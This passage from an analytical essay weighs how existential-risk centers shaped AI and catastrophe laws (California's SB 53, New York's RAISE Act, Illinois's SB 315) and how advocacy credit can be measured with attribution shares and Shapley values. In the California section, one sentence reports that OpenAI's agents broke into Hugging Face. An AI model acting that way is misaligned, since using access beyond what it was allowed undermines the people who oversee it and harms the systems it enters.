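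The institute's initial budget was several times what FLI spends in a year, but it has very little binding force. The Labour government elected in 2024 promised binding rules for the most powerful models, and that October GovAI and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience held a workshop on the expected bill. A year later ministers had still not introduced it. The institute may still lower the risk, since a company that learns of a flaw before release will often fix it, but only where the company has agreed to the test.

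### An American law on catastrophes

The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act is the law closest to the centers' subject. Senators Rob Portman, a Republican, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, introduced it in June 2022, and Congress passed it that December as part of the annual defense bill. It defines existential risk as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction. At least every ten years, the Department of Homeland Security and FEMA, the federal disaster agency, must assess global catastrophic risks, including pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids, supervolcanoes, severe climate change and emerging technologies. FEMA must then add a strategy for protecting civilians to its operational plans, and the department must test the strategy in an exercise.

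These duties fall on government agencies, not companies, and missing them carries no penalty. The first assessment was due in December 2023, but RAND, a research organization that works for the government, published it in October 2024 as *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024). The researchers concluded that global catastrophic risk had been rising and would probably keep rising over the next decade. FEMA then had 180 days to add its strategy, but no strategy appears to be public.

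No center can easily show that it caused any of this. None of FHI, CSER or FLI seems to have published a draft that the senators used, and the committee's press releases credit the senators. The pandemic is an obvious alternative cause, since it was in its third year when Congress passed the Act. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, had worked at FHI, but he did not write the law, and Congress did not name RAND in it.

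COVID-19 does not explain why the bill covers supervolcanoes. Someone on the committee's staff had evidently read the literature on global catastrophic risk, which regularly lists supervolcanoes alongside nuclear war and engineered diseases. The centers produced a good part of that literature, and the inclusion of supervolcanoes is probably the clearest sign in any national law that their list of dangers reached legislators. Lobbying disclosures would show whether any of the groups had paid someone to work on the bill.

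The Act is a small gain by most standards. It regulates no firms, and its only concrete result so far is a report, although other countries could copy the Act.

### State laws on frontier AI

Without a federal law, American states have written the country's main rules for advanced AI. California came first with SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. It covered models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety protocol, be able to shut the model down, hire outside auditors every year and take reasonable care to prevent disasters such as mass casualties. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat, the state could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30% for later violations.

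California has a custom of naming the outside groups that sponsor a bill, which makes the question of authorship unusually easy. SB 1047 had three sponsors:

- The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the lobbying arm of the body that organized the 2023 statement on extinction.
- Encode Justice, now called Encode, began as a youth campaign on AI.
- Economic Security California Action works mainly on incomes and corporate power.

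None of the older centers was a sponsor. FLI was only a supporter, although it was already working with Encode on its campaign against deepfakes.

Wiener had already weakened the bill that August by dropping a proposed state agency and limiting when the attorney general could sue before any harm occurred. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, objecting that it regulated models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings. He then asked a group of academics for advice, and their report influenced Wiener's next attempt.

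That attempt, SB 53, became law exactly a year after the veto and took effect in January 2026. Encode and Economic Security California Action were sponsors again, this time with the Secure AI Project, another new group. The law keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations but applies its main duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, and may not punish staff who raise concerns about catastrophic risks. The law drops the vetoed bill's audits, shutdown requirement and general duty to take care, and replaces its large fines with a maximum of $1 million per violation.

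A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that just reaches the threshold and 0.01% for one with revenue of $10 billion, which the EU could fine 300 times as much. The threshold also leaves a gap, since a company that built a very powerful model before selling anything would not have to publish a plan.

California goes further than Europe by requiring large developers to regularly send state authorities summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use only internally. But the law counts a loss of control as a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury. OpenAI's agents hurt nobody when they broke into Hugging Face, so it is unclear whether the company had to report the break-in to California.

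New York followed with the RAISE Act, sponsored by Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes. The legislature passed a strong version in June 2025, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after the sponsors agreed to bring it much closer to California's law. The changes cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million and removed the ban on dangerous releases. Developers will have to report incidents within 72 hours, much sooner than in California, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them. The Paypers, a trade publication, reported in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) that the state had opened registration for large developers before the law's start on 1 January 2027.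 New York has no equivalent of California's sponsor list, but the bill came from legislators and newer groups such as Encode, and no draft by FHI, CSER or FLI is publicly known.

Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), it is the first state law to require large developers to hire independent auditors every year, starting in 2028. The audit requirement restores an important part of SB 1047 and is closer than the EU's Act to the outside assessment that FLI wanted in 2022. The resemblance is weak evidence of FLI's influence, since auditing is common in finance and legislators could have found the idea in many other places.

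| Measure | Main duties | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Safety protocol, shutdown, yearly audits, reasonable care | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| SB 53, California | Published safety plan, incident reports, whistleblower protection | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act, New York | Published safety plan, incident reports within 72 hours | Starts in January 2027 |
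| SB 315, Illinois | Similar to California and New York, with yearly audits from 2028 | Starts in January 2027 |

The three laws probably cover fewer than a dozen companies, but those companies build nearly all of the most advanced American models. The laws impose weak requirements, mostly that companies describe their own precautions and follow them. A company with a weak plan can comply with California's law if it publishes the plan and follows it. The most likely benefit is that courts, journalists and the company's own staff can hold it to what it wrote. No one can yet say whether that lowers the risk of catastrophe by 2% or not at all.

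### Prospects for a federal law

The state laws have survived attempts to override them. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge in court state laws he considered too burdensome. Congress can still override state laws by statute, which a president cannot do by executive order, and companies have long said they would rather follow one national rule than fifty state rules.

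The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and will take control in January. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, the law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* says that strong legislation is now much more likely, but that Trump would still have to sign it. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of both houses, so a serious bill would need many Republican votes.

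Congress is therefore more likely to hold hearings than to pass a law. If it passes one, the clause on state laws may matter as much as the safety rules. Trump and the companies would presumably want a national standard to replace the states' laws, and Democrats might accept that in return for nationwide rules. Depending on the terms, the law could end Illinois's audit requirement before any audits begin.

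## Attribution share and counterfactual effect

FLI and some of its fiercest critics both wanted the EU to regulate general-purpose AI. If either side had stayed silent, the EU would probably have adopted much the same rules. Judged by counterfactual effect alone, neither side achieved anything, which seems unfair to people who spent years arguing for a position that Google and Microsoft opposed. It helps to ask separately how much of the work an organization did and whether the change would have happened without it.

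### Two measures that can disagree

The parliamentary group for future generations is one of the few bodies in this field to have put numbers on both its attribution share and its counterfactual effect. Sam Hilton, who ran its secretariat and writes online as weeatquince, defined the two measures in a footnote to the 2025 review.

An organization's attribution share is its percentage of all the meaningful work outsiders did to bring about a policy change. The shares of all the organizations involved add up to 100%. An organization's counterfactual effect is the probability that the change would not have happened without its contribution. Counterfactual effects can add up to much more than 100%, or to less.

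Suppose one group writes a proposal, a second persuades a minister to back it, and a third wins over the Treasury. If the change needed all three, it would have failed if any one of them had been missing, so each has a counterfactual effect of 100% and the total is 300%. Now suppose two groups separately write to a minister with the same idea, and either letter would have been enough. Taking away one letter changes nothing, so each group has a counterfactual effect of zero, although the minister would have done nothing if neither had written.

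Attribution shares avoid both odd totals, but they measure effort, which may not change the outcome. A center that did 95% of the outside work on a measure that ministers had already decided to adopt would have a very high share and no counterfactual effect. Someone who made one well-timed phone call might have a very low share and a large counterfactual effect.

Hilton's definition covers only "outsiders", so the attribution share leaves out what civil servants and ministers do, which is usually most of the work on a policy. A share of 50% therefore means half of what campaigners and researchers did, which may be a small part of the total work.

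### The Shapley value

Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, recommends another way to divide credit, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in the early 1950s. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described it as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". Imagine that the organizations behind a change walk into a room one at a time, in random order. Each gets credit for whatever its arrival adds to what the people already in the room could have achieved. Its Shapley value is the average of that credit over every possible order:

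$$\varphi_i(v)=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

*N* is the set of all *n* organizations, *S* is any group of them that excludes organization *i*, and *v(S)* is what that group would have achieved alone. The square brackets contain what *i* adds to the group. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the members of *S* arrive before *i*.

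When three groups are all necessary, only the last to arrive adds anything, because the change is impossible until then. For each group, the only *S* that matters is the other two, and its weight is 2! × 0! / 3!, or one third, so each group gets a third of the credit. When either of two groups is sufficient, the first to arrive achieves the whole change. The only *S* that matters is then the empty set, and its weight is 0! × 1! / 2!, or one half, so each group gets half the credit. Sempere's example of the second case is calculus, which Newton and Leibniz invented independently.

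| Case | Counterfactual effect | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Three groups, all necessary | 100% each | One third each |
| Two groups, either sufficient | Zero each | One half each |
| A minister plus either of two centers | Minister 100%, centers zero | Minister two thirds, centers one sixth each |

The last row is closer to real policymaking, since a center usually can't change a rule without somebody in government. The minister arrives first in a third of the orders and completes the pair in the other two thirds. A center gets the credit only when it arrives second, after the minister. If an evaluator left the minister out, as Hilton's attribution share does, each center's credit would rise from a sixth to a half.

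Shapley's formula is the only one that meets four conditions: the credit adds up to the total, organizations that contribute equally get equal credit, an organization that never adds anything gets none, and an organization's credit for two separate changes is the sum of its credit for each. The formula also ignores the order in which organizations actually joined. Sempere imagines a donor who waits until someone else has paid half the cost of a project, pays the other half and claims the entire benefit. A center that joined a campaign in its final week could make the same claim, but the Shapley value would give it no extra credit for joining late.

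### Objections to sharing out credit

The formula is hard to use in practice because most of its inputs are unknown. To divide credit among four organizations, an evaluator needs to know what each of the 16 possible combinations would have achieved, including the one with no organizations. The evaluator can observe the result only for the combination that actually took part, and has to guess the other 15. A computer could easily handle the dozen or so organizations in this field, although Sempere mentions computing time because the number of combinations doubles with each organization added.

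A participant's share of the credit also depends on how the evaluator groups the participants. Sempere describes a charity that reminds Indian parents to vaccinate their children. If the government counts as one participant, the charity's Shapley value is 250,000 vaccinations. If the evaluator splits the government into ten organizations, all of them necessary, it falls to about 45,000. *Future Proof*, which staff of three research bodies wrote together, raises the same problem. Suppose a measure needed a minister and all three bodies. If the bodies were counted separately, each would get a quarter of the credit, for a total of three quarters. If they were counted as one coalition, they would get half.

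It isn't obvious which causes should count as participants. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* (2026), which argues against dividing credit, compares paying a person to deliver life-saving medicine with paying a robot to do it. A rule that divides credit only among people makes paying the robot look twice as good, though the patient is equally well off. The same problem arises in dividing credit for the EU's AI Act. If ChatGPT's release and FLI's proposals had both been necessary, FLI would get all the credit or half of it, depending on whether the evaluator counts a product launch as a participant.

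A more basic complaint is that counting shares of credit can lead people to choose badly. The essay retells a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a hundred people can be rescued only if four rescuers all take part, but one of the four could save fifty people elsewhere. A rescuer who counted shares would go elsewhere, because a quarter of a hundred lives is fewer than fifty. If the other three are going anyway, that choice saves fifty people instead of a hundred.

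Sempere gives an opposing example. Twenty people can either work on a joint project worth 100 that needs all of them, or each do a separate project worth 10, for a total of 200. Anyone who looks only at counterfactual effects will prefer the joint project, because each person can claim the full 100. The essay argues that people in such cases should work out what the others would do. If the joint project would end when one person left, the other nineteen could turn to their own projects, and leaving would be the better choice.

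Much of this dispute is about timing. *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals*, which defends the Shapley value, accepts Toby Ord's suggestion that the value suits cases where the other participants' decisions are still open. Once the others have committed, only the difference one more participant makes should matter. The paper argues that large charitable funders are usually in the first situation, because other donors watch them and adjust.

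Even then, the Shapley value can encourage duplication. In the defense's example, three teams try to make a vaccine, each with an independent 50% chance of success. Each team has a 12.5% chance of being the only one to succeed. Those chances add up to 37.5%, but the chance that at least one team succeeds is 87.5%. The Shapley value gives each team about 29%, and these shares do add up to 87.5%. But a commenter supposed that success was worth 8 and each attempt cost 2. The net gain would then be 2 with one or two attempts, but only 1 with three. Each team's Shapley value after costs would still be positive, at one third, so all three would go ahead. Three centers that each sent researchers to brief the same department could waste effort in the same way.

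A reader of the 2026 essay pointed out that dividing credit and choosing what to do are different tasks. The Shapley value is reasonable for dividing credit, since it stops three centers from each listing the same law as a whole achievement. A donor deciding whether to fund a center's next year of work needs to know the counterfactual effect, even when it is zero. Parfit came to a similar view. In 1984 he had argued that people must sometimes consider what they do together, as when two people each do something that would have been enough without the other. In *What We Together Do*, Parfit (1988) wrote that "the mistake was mine" and withdrew the argument.

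### How the parliamentary group scored itself

Brian and Hilton scored the group's two main policy successes of 2020–21. They gave each one an impact rating, for how far it advanced the group's goals, and a percentage for each of the two measures. Hilton revised the scores in December 2025 and combined the first success with an earlier one, the creation of the Lords committee on extreme risks.

| Policy change | Scored in | Impact | Attribution share | Counterfactual effect |
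|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK promise to review risk assessment | October 2021 | High | 85% | 67% |
| The same promise and the Lords committee | December 2025 | Medium, with a question mark | 50% | 67% |
| Scottish plans for future generations | October 2021 | Medium | 95% | 95% |
| The same plans | December 2025 | Low | 45% | 95% |

The 85% figure is based on the secretariat's paper about the lessons of COVID-19. Brian and Hilton knew of only one other publication that called for a review of the government's risk assessment, and they had no reason to think officials had taken much interest in it. They supported the case for their own paper by citing the turnout at its launch, emails from officials and a letter from the Deputy National Security Adviser, who thanked Hilton for contributing to the Integrated Review.

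The dates weaken part of this evidence. Cabinet Office staff promised a review of the method in a private email in November 2020, before the launch in February 2021. The launch, which 23 parliamentarians and nine officials attended, can't have caused that promise, although it might have made ministers more willing to repeat it in public that March. The paper could still have caused the promise, since Brian and Hilton say they wrote the paper before the email was sent.

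The Scottish figure of 95% was too high even on the evidence in the group's own report. The secretariat had helped Philippa Whitford, a Scottish National Party MP, draft a resolution that the party's conference passed in November 2020 and that later became a manifesto promise. The group had wanted a bill on the "Wellbeing of Current and Future Generations", but it became one on "Wellbeing and Sustainable Development", a change Brian and Hilton thought was largely due to other charities. Organizations with enough influence to rename the bill had probably done more than 5% of the work. The 95% also counts Whitford's efforts as the group's, because she was one of its vice-chairs. Counting her instead as a Scottish politician pursuing her party's policy would make the secretariat's share far smaller.

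Hilton lowered both attribution shares because other organizations had kept pressing the two governments after 2021. Later efforts can't change who did the work behind a promise made in March 2021, but by 2025 Hilton was in effect scoring the promise together with whatever governments had done about it since. The impact ratings also fell, because both promises had produced less than the group had hoped.

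The counterfactual effects should probably have changed as well. Hilton had feared that the group's gains would disappear without its continued work, but found that other organizations "had picked up the slack" during the twenty months when the group did not exist. So there is a fair chance that one of them would have asked for a review of risk assessment without the group. The unchanged 95% for Scotland is also hard to interpret, because it is the probability that a change would not have happened without the group, and most of that change had not happened.

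### What a policy success cost

Brian and Hilton reported that the APPG for Future Generations could produce a major policy success for about £35,000. The group spent £38,000 in the fifteen months to May 2020 and had one success in that period, the Lords committee. It spent another £63,500 in the next thirteen months, when it claimed two more, the British and Scottish promises. The total of £101,500 works out to just under £34,000 for each of the three successes.

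That calculation gives the group full credit for all three successes. Under the 2025 attribution shares, the group gets 0.50 for the committee and the British promise together and 0.45 for the Scottish plans, a total of 0.95 of a success. Each success then costs about £107,000, three times as much. Hilton did not redo the calculation, so this is only an illustration, and the result depends on how the successes are counted. If the 50% applied to the committee and the promise separately, the group would have 1.45 successes at £70,000 each.

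Low pay also reduced the group's apparent costs. The group estimated that its first period would have cost about £80,000 if its staff had earned what they could elsewhere. Including that raises the cost of 0.95 of a success to about £151,000. Dividing by the number of successes also treats every success as equal, although this amount would still be little to pay for a lasting improvement in how Britain assesses disasters and a lot for a Scottish commissioner post that doesn't exist.

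Dividing by counterfactual effects produces a lower figure of about £63,000 per success, since the 2025 scores add up to 1.62 successes. But costs calculated this way can mislead donors when a success requires several organizations. In one of Sempere's examples, saving a life takes four participants who each spend $5,000. Each can truthfully report that it saved a life for $5,000, yet saving another would cost $20,000. The £101,500 similarly leaves out what *The Big Issue* spent on its campaign for a future generations bill and the time that Martin Rees and CSER's staff donated.

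A donor's counterfactual effect also depends on whether someone else would have funded the same work, as Founders Pledge, which advises donors, warns in *How we think about expected impact in climate philanthropy*. If the chance of that had been 50% here, a donor who covered the group's whole budget would have had to halve the 67%. Another donor was probably hard to find, though, since Hilton stopped working full time for the group at the end of 2020, largely for lack of money.

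### Why an easy success is evidence against influence

Before writing their paper on risk management, Brian and Hilton would have put the chance that the government would review its methods without their paper at less than 10%. Afterwards they raised it to about a third, because "the ease of success here" might mean they had recommended something officials were already planning.

A calculation with Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how an easy success can have this effect. Take 10% as the prior chance that the government was going to act anyway. Suppose that a campaign succeeds quickly 90% of the time when officials already have such a plan, and 20% of the time when they don't. Out of 100 such campaigns, officials would already have a plan in 10, and 9 of those would succeed quickly. Of the other 90, 18 would. That makes 27 quick successes,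 9 of which would have happened without any campaign:

$$P(\text{planned}\mid\text{quick success})=\frac{0.1\times0.9}{0.1\times0.9+0.9\times0.2}=\frac{0.09}{0.27}=\frac{1}{3}$$

The remaining two thirds match the group's counterfactual score of 67%. Brian and Hilton did not publish such a calculation, and the 90% and 20% are invented, so the match shows only that their score was a reasonable response to their doubt. If only 5% of unplanned reforms succeed quickly, rather than 20%, which is plausible for a national security process, two thirds of the quick successes would have happened anyway and the group's counterfactual effect would fall to 33%.

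Brian and Hilton advised other campaigners to push on doors that will open if pushed, and added that there is no benefit in pushing for things that will happen anyway. From outside a department, however, it is hard to tell which changes need the push. An organization that learns to choose easy requests will report more successes, but each will be weaker evidence that it made a difference. CSER staff's advice to fit proposals to policymakers' existing aims carries the same risk.

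Google, Microsoft and the US government all objected to the EU's plans for general-purpose AI, so the EU was less likely to adopt them without anyone pressing for them. This opposition suggests a larger counterfactual effect for the supporters as a group, but much less so for FLI alone, because the other supporters would still have pressed for the plans.

### Tracing how a decision happened

Better evidence about officials' plans would help more than a better formula. *Contribution analysis* (Mayne, 2008) describes a method for cases where an experiment is impossible, as it is here because nobody can rerun 2021 without the parliamentary group. The evaluator first decides which question of cause and effect to answer, then writes down how the work was supposed to lead to the result and what could have gone wrong. Next, the evaluator collects the existing evidence, assembles it into an account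 of the organization's contribution, and looks for weak points. The evaluator then seeks more evidence on those points and revises the account.

For the British promise, the account would be that Hilton wrote a paper, officials read it and decided to review their methods, and ministers announced the review. Mayne also requires the evaluator to judge the other influences. The pandemic is the obvious one, but officials might also have planned a review themselves, or the Centre for Long-Term Resilience might have persuaded them in private meetings.

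Itad's *Tools and Tips* (2021), a guide to evaluating advocacy, recommends contribution analysis for finding out which roles different organizations played, but warns that it is unsuitable for calculating a return on investment or establishing attribution. The method does not produce a percentage. An evaluator who used it here might conclude that the secretariat supplied the detailed criticism of the old method and that the urgency came from the pandemic. That conclusion would be more informative than a figure of 85% or 50%, but harder for a donor to compare with other grants.

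Process tracing, which political scientists use to explain single events, requires stricter evidence. The researcher lists what each explanation implies about the steps leading to a decision, then looks for facts that would be surprising if that explanation were wrong. Some facts can rule out an explanation but do little to confirm it, and others do the reverse.

As with the National AI Strategy, dated early drafts would show whether officials had the idea first. A Cabinet Office work plan that included a review before officials had heard from the secretariat would seriously weaken the group's claim. Even if the review first appeared a week after officials received the paper, the pandemic could still explain why they were looking for ideas.

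Founders Pledge ranks testimony from officials directly involved in a change above testimony from an organization's campaign partners, who are often well informed but have reasons to mislead, according to a reply to a forum post in *joshcmorrison's Quick takes*. By this standard the Deputy National Security Adviser's letter is good evidence, though it was a thank-you letter, and officials who have run a large consultation may send many of those. An interviewer could ask the adviser what would be missing from the Integrated Review if Hilton had never written to the government, and ask the same question of a junior official with no reason to be polite.

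Officials later made two changes that the secretariat had wanted, a longer horizon and less reliance on reasonable worst cases, but other people could easily have suggested both. If officials had adopted an unusual proposal, such as a seven-year horizon, that would have been far better evidence of the secretariat's influence. Another reply to joshcmorrison recommends that campaigners name their initiatives and bills so that they can trace them later. Names are easy to add, but a minister who wants the credit can change them, as happened with the Scottish bill.

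Founders Pledge's *All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations*, a page recommending the group to donors, lists the same successes without either percentage. It reports that 32 parliamentarians attended the launch of the risk paper, along with civil servants. Brian and Hilton's own breakdown comes to 32 people in total, nine of them officials or parliamentary staff. The error is small, but the page repeats the group's own account, so treating it as a second source would count the same evidence twice.

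### Can anyone measure advocacy?

Steven Teles, a political scientist, and Mark Schmitt, a former director of policy at a large foundation, doubt that numbers of this kind are worth much. In *The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy*, published in the Stanford Social Innovation Review in 2011, they argued that politics has too many interacting causes for anyone to evaluate a single project reliably. They compared the American campaigns for health care reform and for a cap on carbon emissions, which both spent huge sums over many years and recruited business allies. Congress passed health care reform in 2010, but the emissions cap never reached the Senate floor. Teles and Schmitt thought the difference might have been mostly "dumb luck".

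If they are right, an evaluator who studies only successful campaigns will draw the wrong lessons. Health campaigners' tactics would look brilliant and climate campaigners' would look foolish, even if both groups were equally skilled. Opponents also adapt, so a tactic that worked once may fail the next time. And the benefits often go to someone other than the organization that did the work, as when a think tank trains a young researcher who then leaves for a more influential job. Any evaluation that ignored this would underrate FHI, whose former staff now work across the field.

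Teles and Schmitt wanted donors to judge organizations rather than particular campaigns, over the longest practical period, and to expect most grants to fail. They compared the ideal evaluator to an intelligence analyst, who knows the people involved and learns which of them to believe. In a later interview, Firetail's *A shield not a sword*, Teles compared advocacy to Russian roulette with 20,000 chambers. A campaigner needs to have a bullet ready, he said, but the outcome depends mostly on the spin. He also said he was "not a complete measurement nihilist" and approved of organizations that measure their work to improve it.

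Evaluators at the Walton Family Foundation replied, also in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, that rigorous evaluation was perfectly feasible. They asked each organization to state in advance what it would do, what would change as a result and how anyone could check. Their main example was a report on teacher quality that they had helped to fund. The US education secretary cited it in a speech, which they called clear and objective evidence of impact. They could verify the citation, but it was only a mention, like Boris Johnson's quotation from Toby Ord at the UN, and doesn't show whether any school changed how it assessed its teachers. Their method works well for the early steps towards a policy but doesn't resolve the difficult step that Teles and Schmitt identified.

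Hilton's review is a better answer, though it doesn't mention Teles and Schmitt. Hilton, writing as weeatquince, said that "impact reporting on policy is doable" and criticized organizations that count meetings or newspaper mentions as impact. Hilton recommended scoring each policy change on its impact, attribution share and counterfactual effect, checking the scores again after five and ten years, and having funders require this.

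The review also partly supports the sceptics. The estimated attribution share fell from 95% to 45% in four years, so the first estimate was not accurate to the nearest five percentage points. People who had done the work produced both sets of scores, and no independent evaluator has published another set. But readers can see that the first Scottish score was too generous only because Brian and Hilton recorded it with their reasons. If they had said only that they had "helped shape" Scottish policy, as FLI's leaders said of the AI Act, there would have been no specific claim to revise.

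The percentages are best treated as recorded judgments, like a forecaster's, which become useful when others can compare them. In a simple check that nobody seems to have tried, an evaluator could ask the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, *The Big Issue*, CSER and the group's secretariat to estimate their own shares of the same policy change without seeing one another's answers. By definition, the shares can't total more than 100%. If the four answers came to 240%, donors would know roughly how much to discount them, even without knowing which organization had exaggerated most.

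## How the centers and their critics claim credit

Hardly anyone in this field, apart from the parliamentary group, has published an estimate of their own share of the credit. FHI's and CSER's most detailed claims are in the impact case studies that Oxford and Cambridge wrote for the Research Excellence Framework (REF), the national assessment of university research. The universities wanted high grades, and some of the people who vouched for their claims were partners or funders. Critics, who have their own motives, have made even larger claims about the power of the same circle of people.

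### How a case study earns its grade

The REF took place in 2014 and 2021, and the next is due in 2029. Panels of academics and outside experts grade each case study from one star to four. Impact counted for a fifth of the overall result in 2014 and a quarter in 2021. Universities submitted more than 6,000 case studies in 2021, and the average time from the start of the research to the end of the impact was about ten years (Stevenson, Grant and colleagues, 2023, *Data enhancement and analysis of the REF 2021 Impact Case Studies*).

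The writer has about 750 words to describe the effects of those ten years. The rest of the form covers a short summary, the research, up to six references and a list of supporting sources. The form has no section for failures, or for what would have happened without the research.

REF 2021's *Index of revisions to the 'Panel criteria and working methods'* (2020) gives the official criteria. Panels judge an impact's "reach", meaning how many of the people who could have been affected actually were, and its "significance", meaning how much it changed things for them. Attendance at an event does not prove significance. The university must have made a "distinct and material contribution" to the impact, but other universities that contributed may claim it too.

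Checking of impact case studies is fairly light. Fast Track Impact's *Latest REF2021 intelligence* (2019) quotes official guidance that allowed at most ten supporting sources and contact details for up to five people. Panels might look at the supporting documents if the REF team audited a case study, but otherwise they relied on the university's description. Published REF 2021 advice suggested that people writing testimonials first discuss the researchers' contribution and its impact with them. Such discussions probably prevent factual mistakes, but witnesses may also learn from them what the university hopes to hear before writing anything.

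The system seems to reward confident statements about cause and effect. Top-graded case studies from 2014 used phrases such as "resulting in" more often than weak ones, and they expressed less doubt than academics usually do. They also had much better evidence, so the style may not explain their grades. Weak case studies contained more inflated adjectives, which suggests that stating claims plainly and with certainty works better than boasting. A top grade did not require proof that a policy had worked. Of 26 top-graded case studies that claimed an effect on policy, only 11 also described how the policy was implemented.

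The REF publishes results only for a university's whole submission in a subject, so outsiders can't look up how FHI's or CSER's case study scored. REF 2029 (2025) keeps the same form and two criteria, so the next round of claims will probably closely resemble the last.

### What Oxford and Cambridge claimed

*Predicting and Understanding Risks to Our Future Life*, Oxford's first case study on existential risk, submitted in 2014, credits Nick Bostrom's advisory work with a "large impact on policy" but does not identify a policy that changed. It lists his lectures, his interviews and organizations he advised, including a US State Department forum, the arms manufacturer BAE Systems and the insurer Amlin. Its closest link to a government decision is a Royal Society report, from a meeting he had advised, that reached a US presidential commission on bioethics. In its summary, as Oxford quoted it,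 the commission called the day "rich in input". The only testimonial came from a BBC education correspondent and supported a claim that 1.2 million people had read an article about Bostrom's work in one day.

The two case studies from 2021 make more ambitious claims. The table sorts the main claims in all three by what each would show if true.

| | Oxford on Bostrom, 2014 | Oxford on FHI, 2021 | Cambridge on CSER, 2021 |
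|---|---|---|---|
| Activity | Advice to companies and official bodies | Talks at DeepMind and the Bank of England | More than 35 expert workshops, and contributions to UN negotiations |
| Attention | Interviews and a widely read BBC article | 250,000 copies of *Superintelligence* sold | Official citations, and mentions of the APPG in Parliament |
| Recommendation | A World Economic Forum council's call for a body to anticipate catastrophes | Proposals by two select committees and an all-party group | The report on existential risk that Finland funded |
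| Change | £900,000 from Amlin for joint research with FHI | Philanthropic money for AI safety, and new policies at OpenAI | A new parliamentary group, a draft bill and OpenAI's delayed publication |

Most entries in the bottom row are changes in what companies, donors or parliamentarians did, and none is a law or a government program. The REF counts such changes as impact, and some may have mattered a great deal.

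Several claims also belong higher in the table than the universities put them. The University of Oxford wrote that FHI's engagement with DeepMind, the Bank of England and others had "contributed to these institutions' emerging policies" on ethical AI, and cited web pages about talks that Bostrom gave. Cambridge claimed a "significant influence" on the European Commission's 2020 white paper on AI and supported it with a copy of CSER's own advice, which is evidence that CSER sent the advice but not that the Commission used it.

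Even the attention figures can be misleading. Oxford stated that *Superintelligence* had "reached over 7,000,000 people". Bostrom's TED talk had 4.8 million views on TED's website and 2.2 million on YouTube, a total of 7 million. Someone who watched the talk twice would count as two people, and presumably most viewers never read the book.

Oxford's best evidence concerns philanthropy. In 2016 the head of Open Philanthropy wrote publicly that *Superintelligence* had helped persuade him to take AI risk seriously. This was years before Oxford needed a testimonial, and before the foundation made its large grants to FHI. Oxford's other evidence, a statement that a program officer at the foundation emailed in October 2020, is weaker. Open Philanthropy had given FHI millions of pounds by then, so in praising the center it was also defending its own judgment.

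### CSER's witnesses

Six of the twelve supporting sources that the University of Cambridge listed for CSER are testimonials. They came from FLI's president, the vice-chair of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a coordinator of the parliamentary group for future generations, the group's co-chair Lord Bird, a professor in Finland and a program lead at the Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies and non-profits. None came from a minister or civil servant describing a decision they had made.

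Cambridge used the statement from FLI's Max Tegmark to show that CSER had influenced FLI. This is plausible because the two organizations are closely connected. But FLI began before CSER had any postdoctoral researchers, so any influence on FLI's founding must have come from CSER's founders, not its research staff. Oxford had told the assessors in 2014 that Bostrom's work inspired the creation of CSER, but Cambridge's account of CSER's founding doesn't mention him.

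The strongest testimonial is about the parliamentary group, which Cambridge called one of the "most tangible consequences" of CSER's policy work. The group's coordinator wrote that it "would not exist" without CSER's research on representing future generations. This may well be true, since a paper co-written by a CSER affiliate had proposed such a group, and Martin Rees was one of the group's first members.

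Accounts of who founded the group have changed. CSER (2018) reported that Cambridge students had created it in October 2017, and in another announcement CSER said that it had "supported the formation" of the group. Hilton (2021), in *A little bit of funding goes a long way*, named the founders as two students, Tildy Stokes and Natalie Jones. In the case study, Cambridge wrote that "CSER researchers created that APPG" with parliamentarians. Jones was both a doctoral student and a CSER research affiliate, which explains much of the difference, but the university also gave CSER a larger role when writing for assessors than the other accounts did.

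According to the case study, CSER created the group on the recommendation of a 2018 paper, but the group already existed in 2017. The group also says on its website that the paper led to its creation, even though the site dates the paper to February 2018. Most likely, the students had the idea during their research and set up the group before the paper came out.

Cambridge did not name the coordinator. In late 2018 the previous secretariat chose Sam Hilton and a colleague to take over, so if either of them wrote the testimonial, they were describing events from before they took over. Hilton was also a research affiliate of CSER, according to APPG for Future Generations' *About the Secretariat*. The REF asked universities to make clear how far a witness had taken part in the events. A job title in the group's secretariat shows this, but it doesn't show whether the witness was also affiliated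 with the center making the claim.

In August 2020, while universities were preparing their REF submissions, the APPG for Future Generations reported that it had "not yet led to any concrete changes in UK policy or law". The university's case study could still be accurate, because the REF accepts a new parliamentary group as an impact, whereas the group was assessing its effect on policy and law. Someone who read only the case study would probably have expected more policy change.

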